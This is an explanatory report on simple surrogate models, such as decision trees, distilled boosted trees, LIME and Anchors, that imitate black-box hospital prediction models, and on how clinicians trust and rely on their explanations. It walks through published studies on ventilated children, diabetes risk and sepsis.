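# Clinician trust and simple surrogates of black-box medical prediction models

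## What is a surrogate of a medical prediction model, and why would a hospital want one?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. In medicine, the complicated model usually estimates a patient's risk of an event such as death or a move to intensive care, using calculations no doctor can follow. The surrogate, often a decision tree small enough to print on a page, gives roughly the same estimates in a form people can read. A hospital may replace the original with the surrogate, or keep the original and show the surrogate to doctors and nurses as an explanation.

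### A warning on the ward

Suppose a patient was admitted to a general medical ward two days ago. Each time a new measurement enters her record, a model recalculates her risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. When her score crosses the high-risk threshold, the ward doctor gets a message on their phone. The doctor can accept the warning and examine her, order more frequent checks and perhaps call the intensive care team, or override it and continue the round.

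*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this kind. The model turns 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and nursing records, into a score from 0 to 100, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for use. In a test on the records of almost 1.8 million past admissions, deterioration followed within 24 hours after only 14% of the scores at or above the high-risk threshold. Only 39% of the scores recorded in the 24 hours before a deterioration reached that threshold. So a patient flagged as high-risk will probably get through the next day without intensive care, but the lack of a warning doesn't mean a patient is safe. Staff will tolerate only so many false alerts. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at a Toronto hospital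 that built its own warning system, CHARTwatch, asked for about two false alerts to each true one.

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match what happened to the patients. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer. Most warnings from a model with an AUC of 0.83 can still be false alarms, because the AUC measures only ranking and deterioration is rare, happening to at most about one hospital patient in twenty.

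### Black boxes and the wish for reasons

A prediction model is a black box when a person cannot work out, by reading it, how it gets from a patient's data to a prediction. Some models are black boxes only because their details are kept secret for commercial reasons. *Demystifying the Black Box* (Moss, Corsar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Bispectral Index, a monitor that estimates depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. The principles of its calculation are public, but the specifics are not. Other models are too complex to follow even when their details are published. A deep neural network passes the data through layers of artificial neurons, with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. An expert can describe in general what the layers do, but nobody can trace how all those numbers together produced a prediction of "high risk" for a particular patient. *Stop Explaining Black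 Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term "black box" to both kinds of model.

Older medical scores are mostly readable. APACHE II, a measure of how ill an intensive care patient is, adds up points for 12 measurements, and anyone can check the sum. A decision tree is readable too. The reader answers a question about the patient at each branching point until reaching a prediction. For example, the first question might be whether the patient is breathing more than 24 times a minute, and the next whether she needs extra oxygen.

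One small tree is easy to follow, but a doctor may not be able to read a surrogate just because it is built from trees. Gradient boosting adds together the outputs of a great many trees, and researchers disagree about whether the result is still readable. eCARTv5 is a model of this kind. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, count gradient-boosted trees among the models that clinicians find hard to interpret, whereas Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, chose them as the readable imitation of a deep network.

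Clinicians want reasons for a prediction partly because they have to answer for how they respond to it. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital about imaginary warnings from a model. The clinicians wanted to be able to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and to compare the model's reasons with their own judgement when they disagreed with it. They also wanted to know where the model fell short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it underperformed.

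People who use a live model have similar wishes. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers about CONCERN, a deterioration model that draws on nurses' documentation, including how often they write notes and record vital signs. One physician remembered a patient whose marker had turned yellow, for increased risk, when staff were documenting a lot for unrelated reasons. A doctor could discount that warning only by knowing what had caused it. Some of the 17 treated the score as one more piece of information and did not much mind how it was produced. But many wanted to know the one value that had turned a patient yellow or red, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that for many models no such single value exists. A surrogate can supply a simple answer of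 that sort whether or not the model's real workings are simple.

### Replacing the black box, or explaining it

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the outputs of a black box, whereas an ordinary model is trained to predict the outcome. Suppose the ward model put a patient's risk at 31% and she went home well. The surrogate would learn from the 31% rather than from the fact that she went home well. Engineers call this kind of training distillation, or mimic learning. A tree trained directly on patients' outcomes may look just like a surrogate, but it is an inherently interpretable model and doesn't imitate another model.

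Che and colleagues intended their surrogate to replace the original model. Once their boosted trees had learned to reproduce a deep network's predictions, the trees could perform the original task by themselves. A hospital would gain a model that is simpler to run and that its staff can inspect. If the trees reproduce the network's predictions well, they also keep most of its accuracy.

In the other arrangement, the black box makes the predictions and the surrogate is shown beside them as an explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) treats this as the normal use, because the simple model is typically less accurate than the one it imitates. The hospital hopes to keep the accuracy of the black box and still give its clinicians reasons. The law can also encourage this. Moss and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection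 regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

If a tree and the ward model disagree about 10 patients in every 100, the tree may be good enough to replace the model but not to explain it. If the tree replaces the model, the disagreements matter only where the tree is wrong, and it may be right about some of the ten. If the tree serves as the explanation, the doctor gets a prediction from the model and, for those ten patients, reasons from a tree that disagrees with it. Even when the tree is right about the patient, it misdescribes the model whose advice the doctor has to accept or override. Accuracy still matters for an explanation, since somebody is acting on the prediction, but so does fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box.

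A surrogate can't match the original model perfectly. Rudin argues that an explanation that did would be equal to the original, so nobody would need the original. Babic and colleagues make the same point. A needlessly complicated model might have an exact simple equivalent, but a hospital that found one would presumably replace the original with it.

Matching outputs do not prove that two models work in the same way. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record without using race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well yet give an entirely false account of how it reached them. Something similar could happen in a hospital. Patients who breathe fast often need extra oxygen, so a surrogate tree might use extra oxygen where the black box uses breathing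 rate, and their predictions would match for nearly every patient.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Clinicians at the bedside can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a set of interviews about hospital prediction tools, one senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would require a rethink.

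### The whole ward or one patient

A global surrogate imitates the black box for all patients, while a local surrogate imitates it only for patients similar to the one at hand. A committee deciding whether to buy a model would want a global surrogate, to see what drives the scores in general. A doctor treating one patient would want a local surrogate, to see what drives that patient's score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a similar distinction between trusting a model enough to put it into use and trusting a single prediction enough to act on it.

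LIME builds local surrogates. It generates many altered versions of a case, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple model that gives most weight to the versions closest to the original. The paper that introduced LIME gives the example of a patient whom a model has classed as having flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A local surrogate can be right about one patient and useless for the next. For example, potassium level might dominate the estimate for someone with failing kidneys but hardly matter for the rest of the ward.

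The flu example is also an attribution explanation, which is a list of input features scored by how much each moved the prediction. SHAP, a common method for producing such lists, uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit among the inputs. In one of the high-risk cases that Brown and colleagues showed to nurses and physicians, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission had a very large score. Such a list is quick to read, but it is not a model, and Moss and colleagues consider the limited use of SHAP scores for "what if" questions a drawback. With a tree, a doctor can follow the other branch to see what the prediction would be if the patient's breathing slowed down. That prediction comes from the tree, so it is only as good as the tree's fidelity to the original model.

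Brown and colleagues also tested explanations in the form of a rule. One rule was roughly that if a patient was on extra oxygen and her lactate, breathing rate and heart rate were above certain values, the model would put her at high risk almost regardless of the rest of her record. Such a rule is close to a single path through a tree. But much of the evidence about how clinicians respond to explanations concerns attribution lists, and how far it applies to trees is partly guesswork.

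### Trust, reliance and the two questions

Schwartz and colleagues use a definition of trust that covers both a user's confidence in a system's recommendations and the user's willingness to act on them. Because a clinician can have one without the other, this report uses "trust" for what clinicians say they feel about a model and "reliance" for whether they act on its advice. A doctor who rates the ward model poorly on a questionnaire, yet goes to the bedside every time it sends an alert, has low trust and high reliance. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which physicians who did not trust a model's output still watched the patient more closely.

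Hospital records contain evidence of how much staff rely on a model. Pou-Prom and colleagues counted the share of CHARTwatch alerts after which staff took vital signs as often as the agreed procedure required. The weekly share averaged 65% in the first months and 74% about a year later. Such a rise is good only if the alerts warranted a response.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, a doctor relies on a model appropriately when she hurries to a patient in real trouble but not to one whose score rose because of extra paperwork. This is hard to measure on a working ward, because when a patient stays well after a warning, the warning may have been false or the doctor's visit may have kept the patient well. Testing doctors on prepared cases with known answers avoids this problem but is less realistic.

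Automation bias is following a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms of it, acting on incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came. For example, a clinician might send a patient to intensive care because of a score that the examination contradicts, or walk past a grey, sweating patient because no alert has come to their phone. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. In the prescribing scenarios of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut participants' errors by 59%, but incorrect alerts raised them by 87%.

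The argument for showing clinicians a surrogate is that reasons will help them tell a good warning from a bad one. This works only if their decisions depend on how good the explanation is. One question, then, is whether clinicians accept advice more readily when the explanation has high fidelity and override it more readily when fidelity is low. They can't judge fidelity by looking at a tree, because one that matches the black box for 70% of patients can look just as convincing as one that matches it for 98%. Another question is when a simple explanation misleads doctors, making them more confident in a complex model without helping them understand it any better. Babic and colleagues call what these doctors gain "ersatz understanding".

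## How is a deep model turned into trees?

All surrogate methods start by running the deep network on patients and recording its predictions, because nobody can read the network itself. Anyone with access to the network can do this. The methods differ mostly in which patients they use, many of whom are synthetic.

### Questioning the network

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree by running cases through a neural network. An ordinary tree-growing program has only a fixed set of patients with known outcomes. It finds the question that best separates those who deteriorated from those who didn't, divides the patients by their answers, and repeats this within each group. The groups soon get small, so near the bottom of the tree the choice of question may depend on five or six people.

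TREPAN can make up as many new patients as it needs for the network to classify. It first replaces each real patient's outcome with the network's classification. Then, at each branching point, it adds invented patients until there are at least 1,000 cases in total (the number is adjustable) before choosing the question. The invented patients must fit the answers higher up the tree, such as "breathing more than 24 times a minute" and "not on extra oxygen". TREPAN draws the remaining values at random, one feature at a time, from that feature's distribution in the training data.

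TREPAN first grows the branch with the highest score, which is the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it grows before a branch with 5% of the cases and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. A branch stops growing once nearly all its cases seem to belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 questions, because a tree that closely matches the network may be too large to read.

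TREPAN allows simple questions such as "is the breathing rate over 24?" and also questions such as "are at least two of these three things true?", a format doctors know from bedside checklists. The second kind keeps the tree short but makes each question longer, so Craven and Shavlik counted conditions as well as questions when they compared trees for simplicity.

### From yes-or-no answers to soft targets

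Ten years later, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small models to copy large collections of models, a method they called model compression. They wanted a model that would fit on a device with little computing power, such as a hearing aid, and didn't need people to be able to read it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea, named it distillation, and explained why the copy should learn from the large model's probabilities, or "soft" targets. TREPAN had recorded only the network's class for each case, a "hard" target.

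Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network will give "car" almost all of the probability, but it will still give "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". The label "BMW" doesn't include this information about similarity. In one experiment, they distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a smaller one, leaving every 3 out of the smaller network's training data. The soft targets for the other digits still indicated which of them looked a bit like a 3. After the researchers corrected a single setting that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

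A deterioration warning has only two classes, so the soft target is just the predicted risk. It still contains more information than the outcome. Suppose two patients both went home, but the network had put one's risk at 4% and the other's at 42%. From the soft targets, the surrogate can learn that the second patient resembled people who deteriorated. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, and soft targets smooth some of it out because the network learned from many patients. According to Hinton and colleagues, this is why a small model can often be trained on much less data when it learns from soft targets.

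The advantage depends on the network's predictions being uncertain. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* notes that if the original model is too accurate and too confident, its soft targets resemble hard ones and offer little extra benefit. One remedy is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Another remedy is to train the surrogate to predict the raw scores, as Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) did with a single ordinary decision tree in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*.

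With two classes, the raw score amounts to the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, 1% and 0.1% are as far apart as 50% and 9%. A tree trained on raw scores may therefore use splits to separate patients whom no clinician would treat differently, while a tree trained on probabilities will mostly ignore the difference. Probabilities seem the better training target for a warning system.

### Boosted trees in place of the network

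Che and colleagues applied distillation to data from children on ventilators in intensive care. They trained a deep network on the children's actual outcomes, such as whether a child died within 60 days of admission. They then fitted gradient-boosted trees to the network's predicted probabilities for these children, using the same measurements as inputs and minimizing the average squared difference. For a new child, the trees estimate the risk directly from the measurements, without the network.

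Gradient boosting builds trees one after another. The first makes a rough estimate, and each later tree estimates the remaining errors and adds a correction to the total. Che and colleagues shrank each correction to a tenth of its size so that no single tree could dominate, and stopped at 100 trees. Each tree was three questions deep, with at most eight endpoints.

A tree of that size has up to seven questions, so the whole surrogate may contain 700. Che and colleagues conceded that this is harder to interpret than a single tree, where one patient follows one path. They also tried single trees as imitators, but these predicted outcomes less well. They offered clinicians a summary of the surrogate, which is itself an approximation of the network: a ranking of the measurements the trees relied on most and a printout of the most important tree.

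Che and colleagues also tried a version with an extra model between the network and the trees. They took the numbers produced by the network's last hidden layer, from which the network calculates its prediction, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict the children's outcomes. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. They then trained the boosted trees to match these probabilities instead of the network's own.

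This matters only if the trees are used to explain the network rather than replace it, because they describe the logistic regression, whose prediction for a particular child may differ from the network's.

### Six invented patients

An example with six patients can show the whole procedure. Suppose the black box uses many measurements, but the surrogate can use only breathing rate and extra oxygen, and each tree can have only one question.

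| Patient | Breaths a minute | Extra oxygen | Black-box risk | What happened | Surrogate, one tree | Surrogate, two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | No | 4% | Went home | 10% | 2% |
| B | 16 | Yes | 16% | Deteriorated | 10% | 18% |
| C | 18 | No | 10% | Went home | 10% | 2% |
| D | 26 | No | 42% | Went home | 60% | 52% |
| E | 28 | Yes | 66% | Deteriorated | 60% | 68% |
| F | 30 | Yes | 72% | Went home | 60% | 68% |

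The best first question is whether the patient breathes more than 22 times a minute. The first tree then predicts the average black-box risk in each group, which is 10% for the three slow breathers and 60% for the three fast breathers. With errors measured in percentage points, the squared errors add up to 576, compared with 2,725 if the first question had been about oxygen.

The second tree predicts the errors left by the first, whose estimate is, for example, 6 points too low for B and 18 points too high for D. Whether a patient is on oxygen is now the better question to split on. The first tree's estimates are on average 8 points too low for patients on oxygen and 8 points too high for the others, so the second tree adds 8 for those on oxygen and subtracts 8 for the rest. This reduces the squared errors to 192. Che and colleagues' method would have added only a tenth of each correction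 and run for many more rounds.

A tree trained on the six patients' actual outcomes would start with oxygen instead. One of the three slow breathers and one of the three fast breathers deteriorated, so the question about 22 breaths would appear useless. B was unlucky and F was lucky, and with only six patients that is enough to hide the effect of breathing rate. With 6,000 patients, most of the luck would cancel out, so soft targets would help less.

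Suppose the ward gets a warning whenever the estimated risk is above 50%. The black box warns about E and F. The surrogate also warns about D, whose risk it estimates at 52%, so it matches the black box on five of the six patients. A tree trained only on the black box's yes-or-no warnings would match all six with a single question, whether the breathing rate is above 27. But it would give A and D the same answer, although the black box estimates D's risk of deteriorating as ten times A's. Soft targets carry more information, but a surrogate trained on them doesn't necessarily match more of the warnings.

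### Patients who do not exist

The six patients in the table don't determine exactly where the first threshold belongs. None of them has a rate between 18 and 26 breaths a minute, and 22 is just the midpoint. Running the black box on made-up patients with rates of 20, 22 and 24 would locate the threshold more precisely.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a method that grows a tree using artificial patients. The program first fits a mixture of bell curves to the data on real patients, with each component representing a cluster of similar people. At the end of each branch, it draws a fresh batch of artificial patients from the mixture, restricted to those who would reach that branch. In the experiment on diabetes risk, a batch was 1,000 patients. The black box labels each batch, and the program looks for the feature and threshold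 that divide the labels most cleanly.

Gini impurity measures how clean a batch is. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so a batch that is half high-risk and half low-risk has an impurity of 0.5, and a batch with only one class has 0. If a question divides the half-and-half batch into two equal groups, one 90% high-risk and the other 10%, each group has an impurity of 0.18, so the gain, or drop in impurity, is 0.32. The program weights each gain by the share of patients who reach the branch, splits the branch with the largest weighted gain, and repeats this until the tree reaches its size limit.

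The fresh batches reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. The diabetes experiment had 404 training patients and 384 features. After five even splits, about 13 real patients would remain in each branch, and at least one of the 384 features would nearly always separate them by chance. That feature is much less likely to separate 1,000 new patients. Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the batches get larger, the tree approaches the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data.

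An older method, born-again trees, also used artificial patients, but it drew them from the whole population and discarded those who did not belong in the branch. If one patient in 1,000 belongs there, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by cutting off the bell curves at the branch's thresholds and drawing only from what remains.

All this assumes that the artificial patients resemble real ones. TREPAN draws every feature separately, and Bastani and colleagues' mixture treats features as independent within each cluster. But the features in the diabetes data were diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details, which clearly depend on one another. Sampling in these ways can easily produce a patient with an insulin prescription and no diabetes, or a man with a pregnancy-related diagnosis. The black box will still return a risk for him, but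 it was trained on nobody like him, so the number means very little.

The tree then uses some of its few questions to describe how the black box handles patients who could not exist. Larger batches of artificial patients don't help, because the proof applies to the population in the statistical description, not to the patients on the ward. Measuring fidelity on artificial patients would also hide the problem, but Bastani and colleagues measured it on real patients they had held back.

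An alternative is to use only real patients, as Che and colleagues did, but opinions differ on how well that works. Hinton and colleagues found that reusing the original training data works well. *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* calls the results of reusing it suboptimal and proposes adding artificial cases from a generative network, a model trained to produce realistic data. This should produce fewer impossible patients, such as pregnant men. However, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues write in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* that how to generate meaningful artificial patients is still an open question.

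### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

The methods so far imitate a black box that has already been trained. Networks with about the same accuracy can need trees of different sizes to imitate them, so it might be better to look from the start for a network that a small tree can imitate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues do this in *Beyond Sparsity* (2018) with a technique called tree regularisation.

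Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to make its prediction errors small. Tree regularisation adds a penalty for being hard to imitate with a decision tree. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues turn the network's current predictions into yes-or-no answers, train a decision tree to reproduce them, and measure the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. They multiply this average by a number that sets how much simplicity matters relative to accuracy, and add the result to the prediction error.

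Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the total, which requires calculating how a tiny change in the weight would change the penalty. This can't be calculated directly because the penalty comes from a tree, which gains or loses whole questions instead of changing smoothly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the average number of questions directly from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly, so training can use it. They kept retraining the small network on recent examples because its estimates became less accurate as the main network changed.

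Wu and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 14 yes-or-no features, seven of which were noise. With a very weak penalty, the tree that imitated the network had nine questions, three of them about noise features. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, the tree had three questions, all about relevant features and consistent with the rule used to create the data.

The tree is still a surrogate, and it disagrees with the network about some patients. If the penalty is too strong, both models become too simple and less accurate. Only the people who train the network can use the technique, so it doesn't help a hospital that has bought a finished model.

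### Surrogates for one patient

A local surrogate has an easier task, because it only has to match the black box near one patient. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered versions of a case, gives each version less weight the further it is from the original. In Ribeiro and colleagues' formula the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ gets 37% of the original's weight, and one at twice that distance gets less than 2%. LIME then picks a small number of features and fits a weighted sum of them to the black box's predictions, with errors on nearby versions counting most.

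LIME produces a list of scores rather than a tree, although its general formula would allow a tree. When it alters tables of measurements, it usually treats the features as independent, so it also produces impossible patients. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested estimating the faithfulness from the altered versions and showing it to the user. LIME also generates these versions at random, so a second run on the same patient can produce a somewhat different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

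Someone who reads a LIME list also can't tell which other patients it applies to. The list may show that fast breathing raised the risk for patient D, but not whether it does the same for the patient in the next bed. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the list with a rule that states which patients it covers. For patient F, the rule might be that anyone who breathes more than 27 times a minute and is on extra oxygen gets a warning. A rule counts as an anchor if the black box gives the same answer for at least 95% of altered versions of the patient's record that still satisfy the rule.

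The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the possible additions on altered cases and keeps the one that best preserves the prediction, running the black box most often on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It stops when there is enough statistical confidence that the rule preserves the prediction in more than 95% of altered cases. Short rules are better because they usually cover more patients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that a global tree misleads people because they can't see where it is faithful to the model, whereas an anchor doesn't apply to patients outside its conditions. However, many patients fall outside any given rule. Patients close to the warning threshold may need long rules, and they are the ones about whom a doctor is most likely to want an explanation.

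Neither method uses medical knowledge. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) presents a local surrogate for hospital records, where a patient is a series of visits and each visit is a set of diagnosis codes. The codes come from ICD-9, which groups related diagnoses in a hierarchy. For example, codes 276.1 and 276.2 both belong to group 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance.

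Doctor XAI first searches the hospital's records for the real patients most similar to the one at hand. It measures similarity with the family tree of diagnosis codes, scoring each pair of codes between 0 and 1 by how closely they are related. By the formula in Panigutti and colleagues, 276.1 and 276.2 score 0.75, while 276.1 and a disease of the oesophagus score 0 because they meet only at the top of the tree. The program combines these scores into a distance between visits and then between whole histories.

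Next it makes variations of these neighbours by deleting related diagnoses together. Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a patient with seven different codes over four visits. Deleting codes one by one would allow 128 combinations, most of which remove only some of the codes for a kind of illness. The seven codes belong to three groups, so deleting whole groups allows only eight combinations, none of which leaves a kind of illness partly deleted. The black box then predicts the next visit's diagnoses for every variation.

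A decision tree can't take a series of visits as input, so Doctor XAI first converts each history into one number per code. A code's number is a sum, with a half added if the code appears in the last visit, a quarter if it appears in the one before, and so on. In the example, code 276.2 appears in the first and last of four visits and gets 0.5625. The program trains a tree on these numbers and the black box's predictions, then follows the patient's path through it. The conditions along that path, joined by "and", are the explanation.

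Deleting diagnoses is safer than inventing them, since each artificial patient is a real patient with some history removed. But deletion can still produce implausible records. For example, a patient might lose the code for a disease but keep the codes for its complications, if these belong to different groups in the classification.

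## What happened when surrogates were tried on hospital data?

Nearly all tests of tree surrogates on hospital data have been retrospective, meaning researchers ran the models on stored records of patients whose outcomes they already knew, and no doctor acted on the predictions. These studies can measure how well a surrogate predicts, and they sometimes reveal odd behavior in the black box, but they can't show whether patients do better when a hospital uses the surrogate.

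### Children on ventilators

Che and colleagues used data on 398 children with severe respiratory failure who were in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Eighty of them died within 60 days. The models used 27 fixed facts about each child, such as the admission diagnosis, and 21 daily measurements from the first four days on a ventilator. About 13% of the values were missing, so Che and colleagues filled the gaps with the average or the most common value.

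They trained three kinds of network. An LSTM, which reads a child's measurements day by day, was the best at predicting death. Another was an autoencoder, which first learns to reconstruct records with some values hidden and then learns to predict the outcome. The table gives average AUCs for predicting whether a child would die and whether the child would have more than 14 ventilator-free days (fewer is worse).

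| Model | AUC, death | AUC, ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree trained on outcomes | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Logistic regression trained on outcomes | 0.689 | 0.760 |
| Boosted trees trained on outcomes | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| Boosted surrogate of the LSTM | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| Boosted surrogate of the autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.779 | 0.782 |
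| Single-tree surrogate of the autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.699 | 0.693 |

For deaths, the best surrogate had an AUC of 0.779, slightly above the LSTM and 0.056 above boosted trees trained directly on the outcomes. Che and colleagues tested each model on 25 small groups, each with about 80 children and about 16 deaths, and the AUCs of these models varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.07. The surrogate's advantage over the LSTM was a tenth of that, and its advantage over the boosted trees was also less than one standard deviation.

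The surrogate's lead over the directly trained trees could still be real. It would be fairly convincing if it were similar in nearly every group, but Che and colleagues reported only the averages and standard deviations. They also tried six boosted surrogates, and the highest of six scores is usually partly luck. For ventilator-free days, the surrogate of the LSTM did worse than both the LSTM and the directly trained boosted trees, so learning from a network doesn't always help.

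The best surrogate contains up to 100 trees. A single tree that imitated the same network had an AUC of only 0.699 for deaths, a gap of 0.080, which is larger than one standard deviation. The comparison may be unfair to single trees, because Che and colleagues let theirs grow until every endpoint was pure. A network gives nearly every child a slightly different risk, so a tree grown this way could end up with almost as many endpoints as there were children in the training data. It would be hard to read and would probably overfit. The experiment doesn't show how well a tree with, say, ten questions would have done.

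Che and colleagues reported no fidelity scores. The best surrogate had a higher AUC for predicting death than the network it imitated (0.779 against 0.746), so the two must have ranked some children differently. This difference is a drawback only if the surrogate has to explain the network.

The most important measurements also depended on which model the trees imitated, so a doctor who asked what drove the risk would have got a different short list from each. When the trees imitated the autoencoder's own predictions of death, the top measurement was the oxygenation index on day 1. When they imitated the logistic regression built on the same autoencoder, it was the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen supplied, at the start of ventilation. Only the average airway pressure on day 1 was in the top four of both lists. Several of these measurements describe how well the lungs take up oxygen,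 so one can often substitute for another. No measurement accounted for more than about 7% of the total importance in any model of deaths.

The best predictions used measurements from four days, so a hospital would also have to wait for them. With only the fixed facts and the first set of measurements, the best surrogate's AUC for predicting death fell to 0.730.

### Finding a fault in a diabetes model

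Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate to look for faults in a random forest, a black-box model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The model classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The data came from one healthcare provider and included 174 test patients.

The forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 out of 1 on the test patients. F1 is high only if most of the patients a model labels high-risk have the disease and the model also catches most of those who have it. Because only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, a model that labelled everybody high-risk would score 0.21. Clinicians could therefore learn little about diabetes from a surrogate of this forest, however closely it matched the forest's predictions.

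The surrogate tree had better fidelity than trees from two older methods at every size Bastani and colleagues tried. They measured fidelity with F1 too, this time counting the forest's labels as the right answers. They repeated the comparison with an ordinary tree-growing program on several other datasets. In one with 97 prostate cancer patients, the forest scored 0.749 against the true outcomes. Against the forest's labels, the surrogate tree scored 0.900 and the ordinary tree 0.818. A tree can thus imitate a model much better than the model predicts patients' outcomes.

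Hospital staff who were shown a tree as the explanation of a model would expect to see the same tree if engineers built it again. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, counting the questions that matched in feature, threshold and position. With 20,000 artificial patients per sample, the share of matching questions was 0.67, compared with 0.25 for born-again trees. Even with the better method, about a third of the questions changed between runs.

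Forty-six graduate students who had studied machine learning answered questions that tested whether they could read the trees. None of the questions required medical training. For example, students had to say how the tree would classify a certain patient, or for which group of patients smoking mattered. They did at least as well with a 31-node tree as with a shorter list of if-then rules. On a question about patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. This is decent evidence that technically trained people can follow a tree of that size when they have a minute or two per question, but doctors and nurses on a busy ward may find it harder.

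The most useful result was a strange pattern in the part of the tree that dealt with patients over 50 who had high cholesterol. The tree classified these patients as low-risk for diabetes if they also had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high-risk otherwise. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these other diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients who had one of them had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have noticed their diabetes risk and advised them how to reduce it, while the rest might not have known they were at risk.

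Bastani and colleagues confirmed in the data that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. They also found this pattern in the forest, not just in the tree. The pattern could lead to harm, because a clinic that offered prevention only to patients labelled high-risk might withdraw it from people who were low-risk only because of earlier care.

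An ordinary ranking of features would not have shown this. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential features, because they mattered only within one group of patients. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk overall but was negatively correlated with it among older patients with high cholesterol.

A tree from a second provider, with 402 patients, showed that doctors there used different codes for the same conditions. They recorded "mixed hyperlipidemia", a form of high cholesterol, for 19% of patients, compared with 2% at the first provider. A model that relied on one of these codes could fail at another hospital even if the patients' health were no different.

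### Sepsis and HIV

Wu and colleagues worked with far more patients. They used hourly records of 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to predict five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. They also used records of 53,236 people with HIV to predict 15 outcomes, including whether treatment suppressed the virus and whether patients had trouble taking their drugs as prescribed. (The paper gives the number of sepsis patients in the test as 294, but its three groups add up to the total only if the number was 2,947.)

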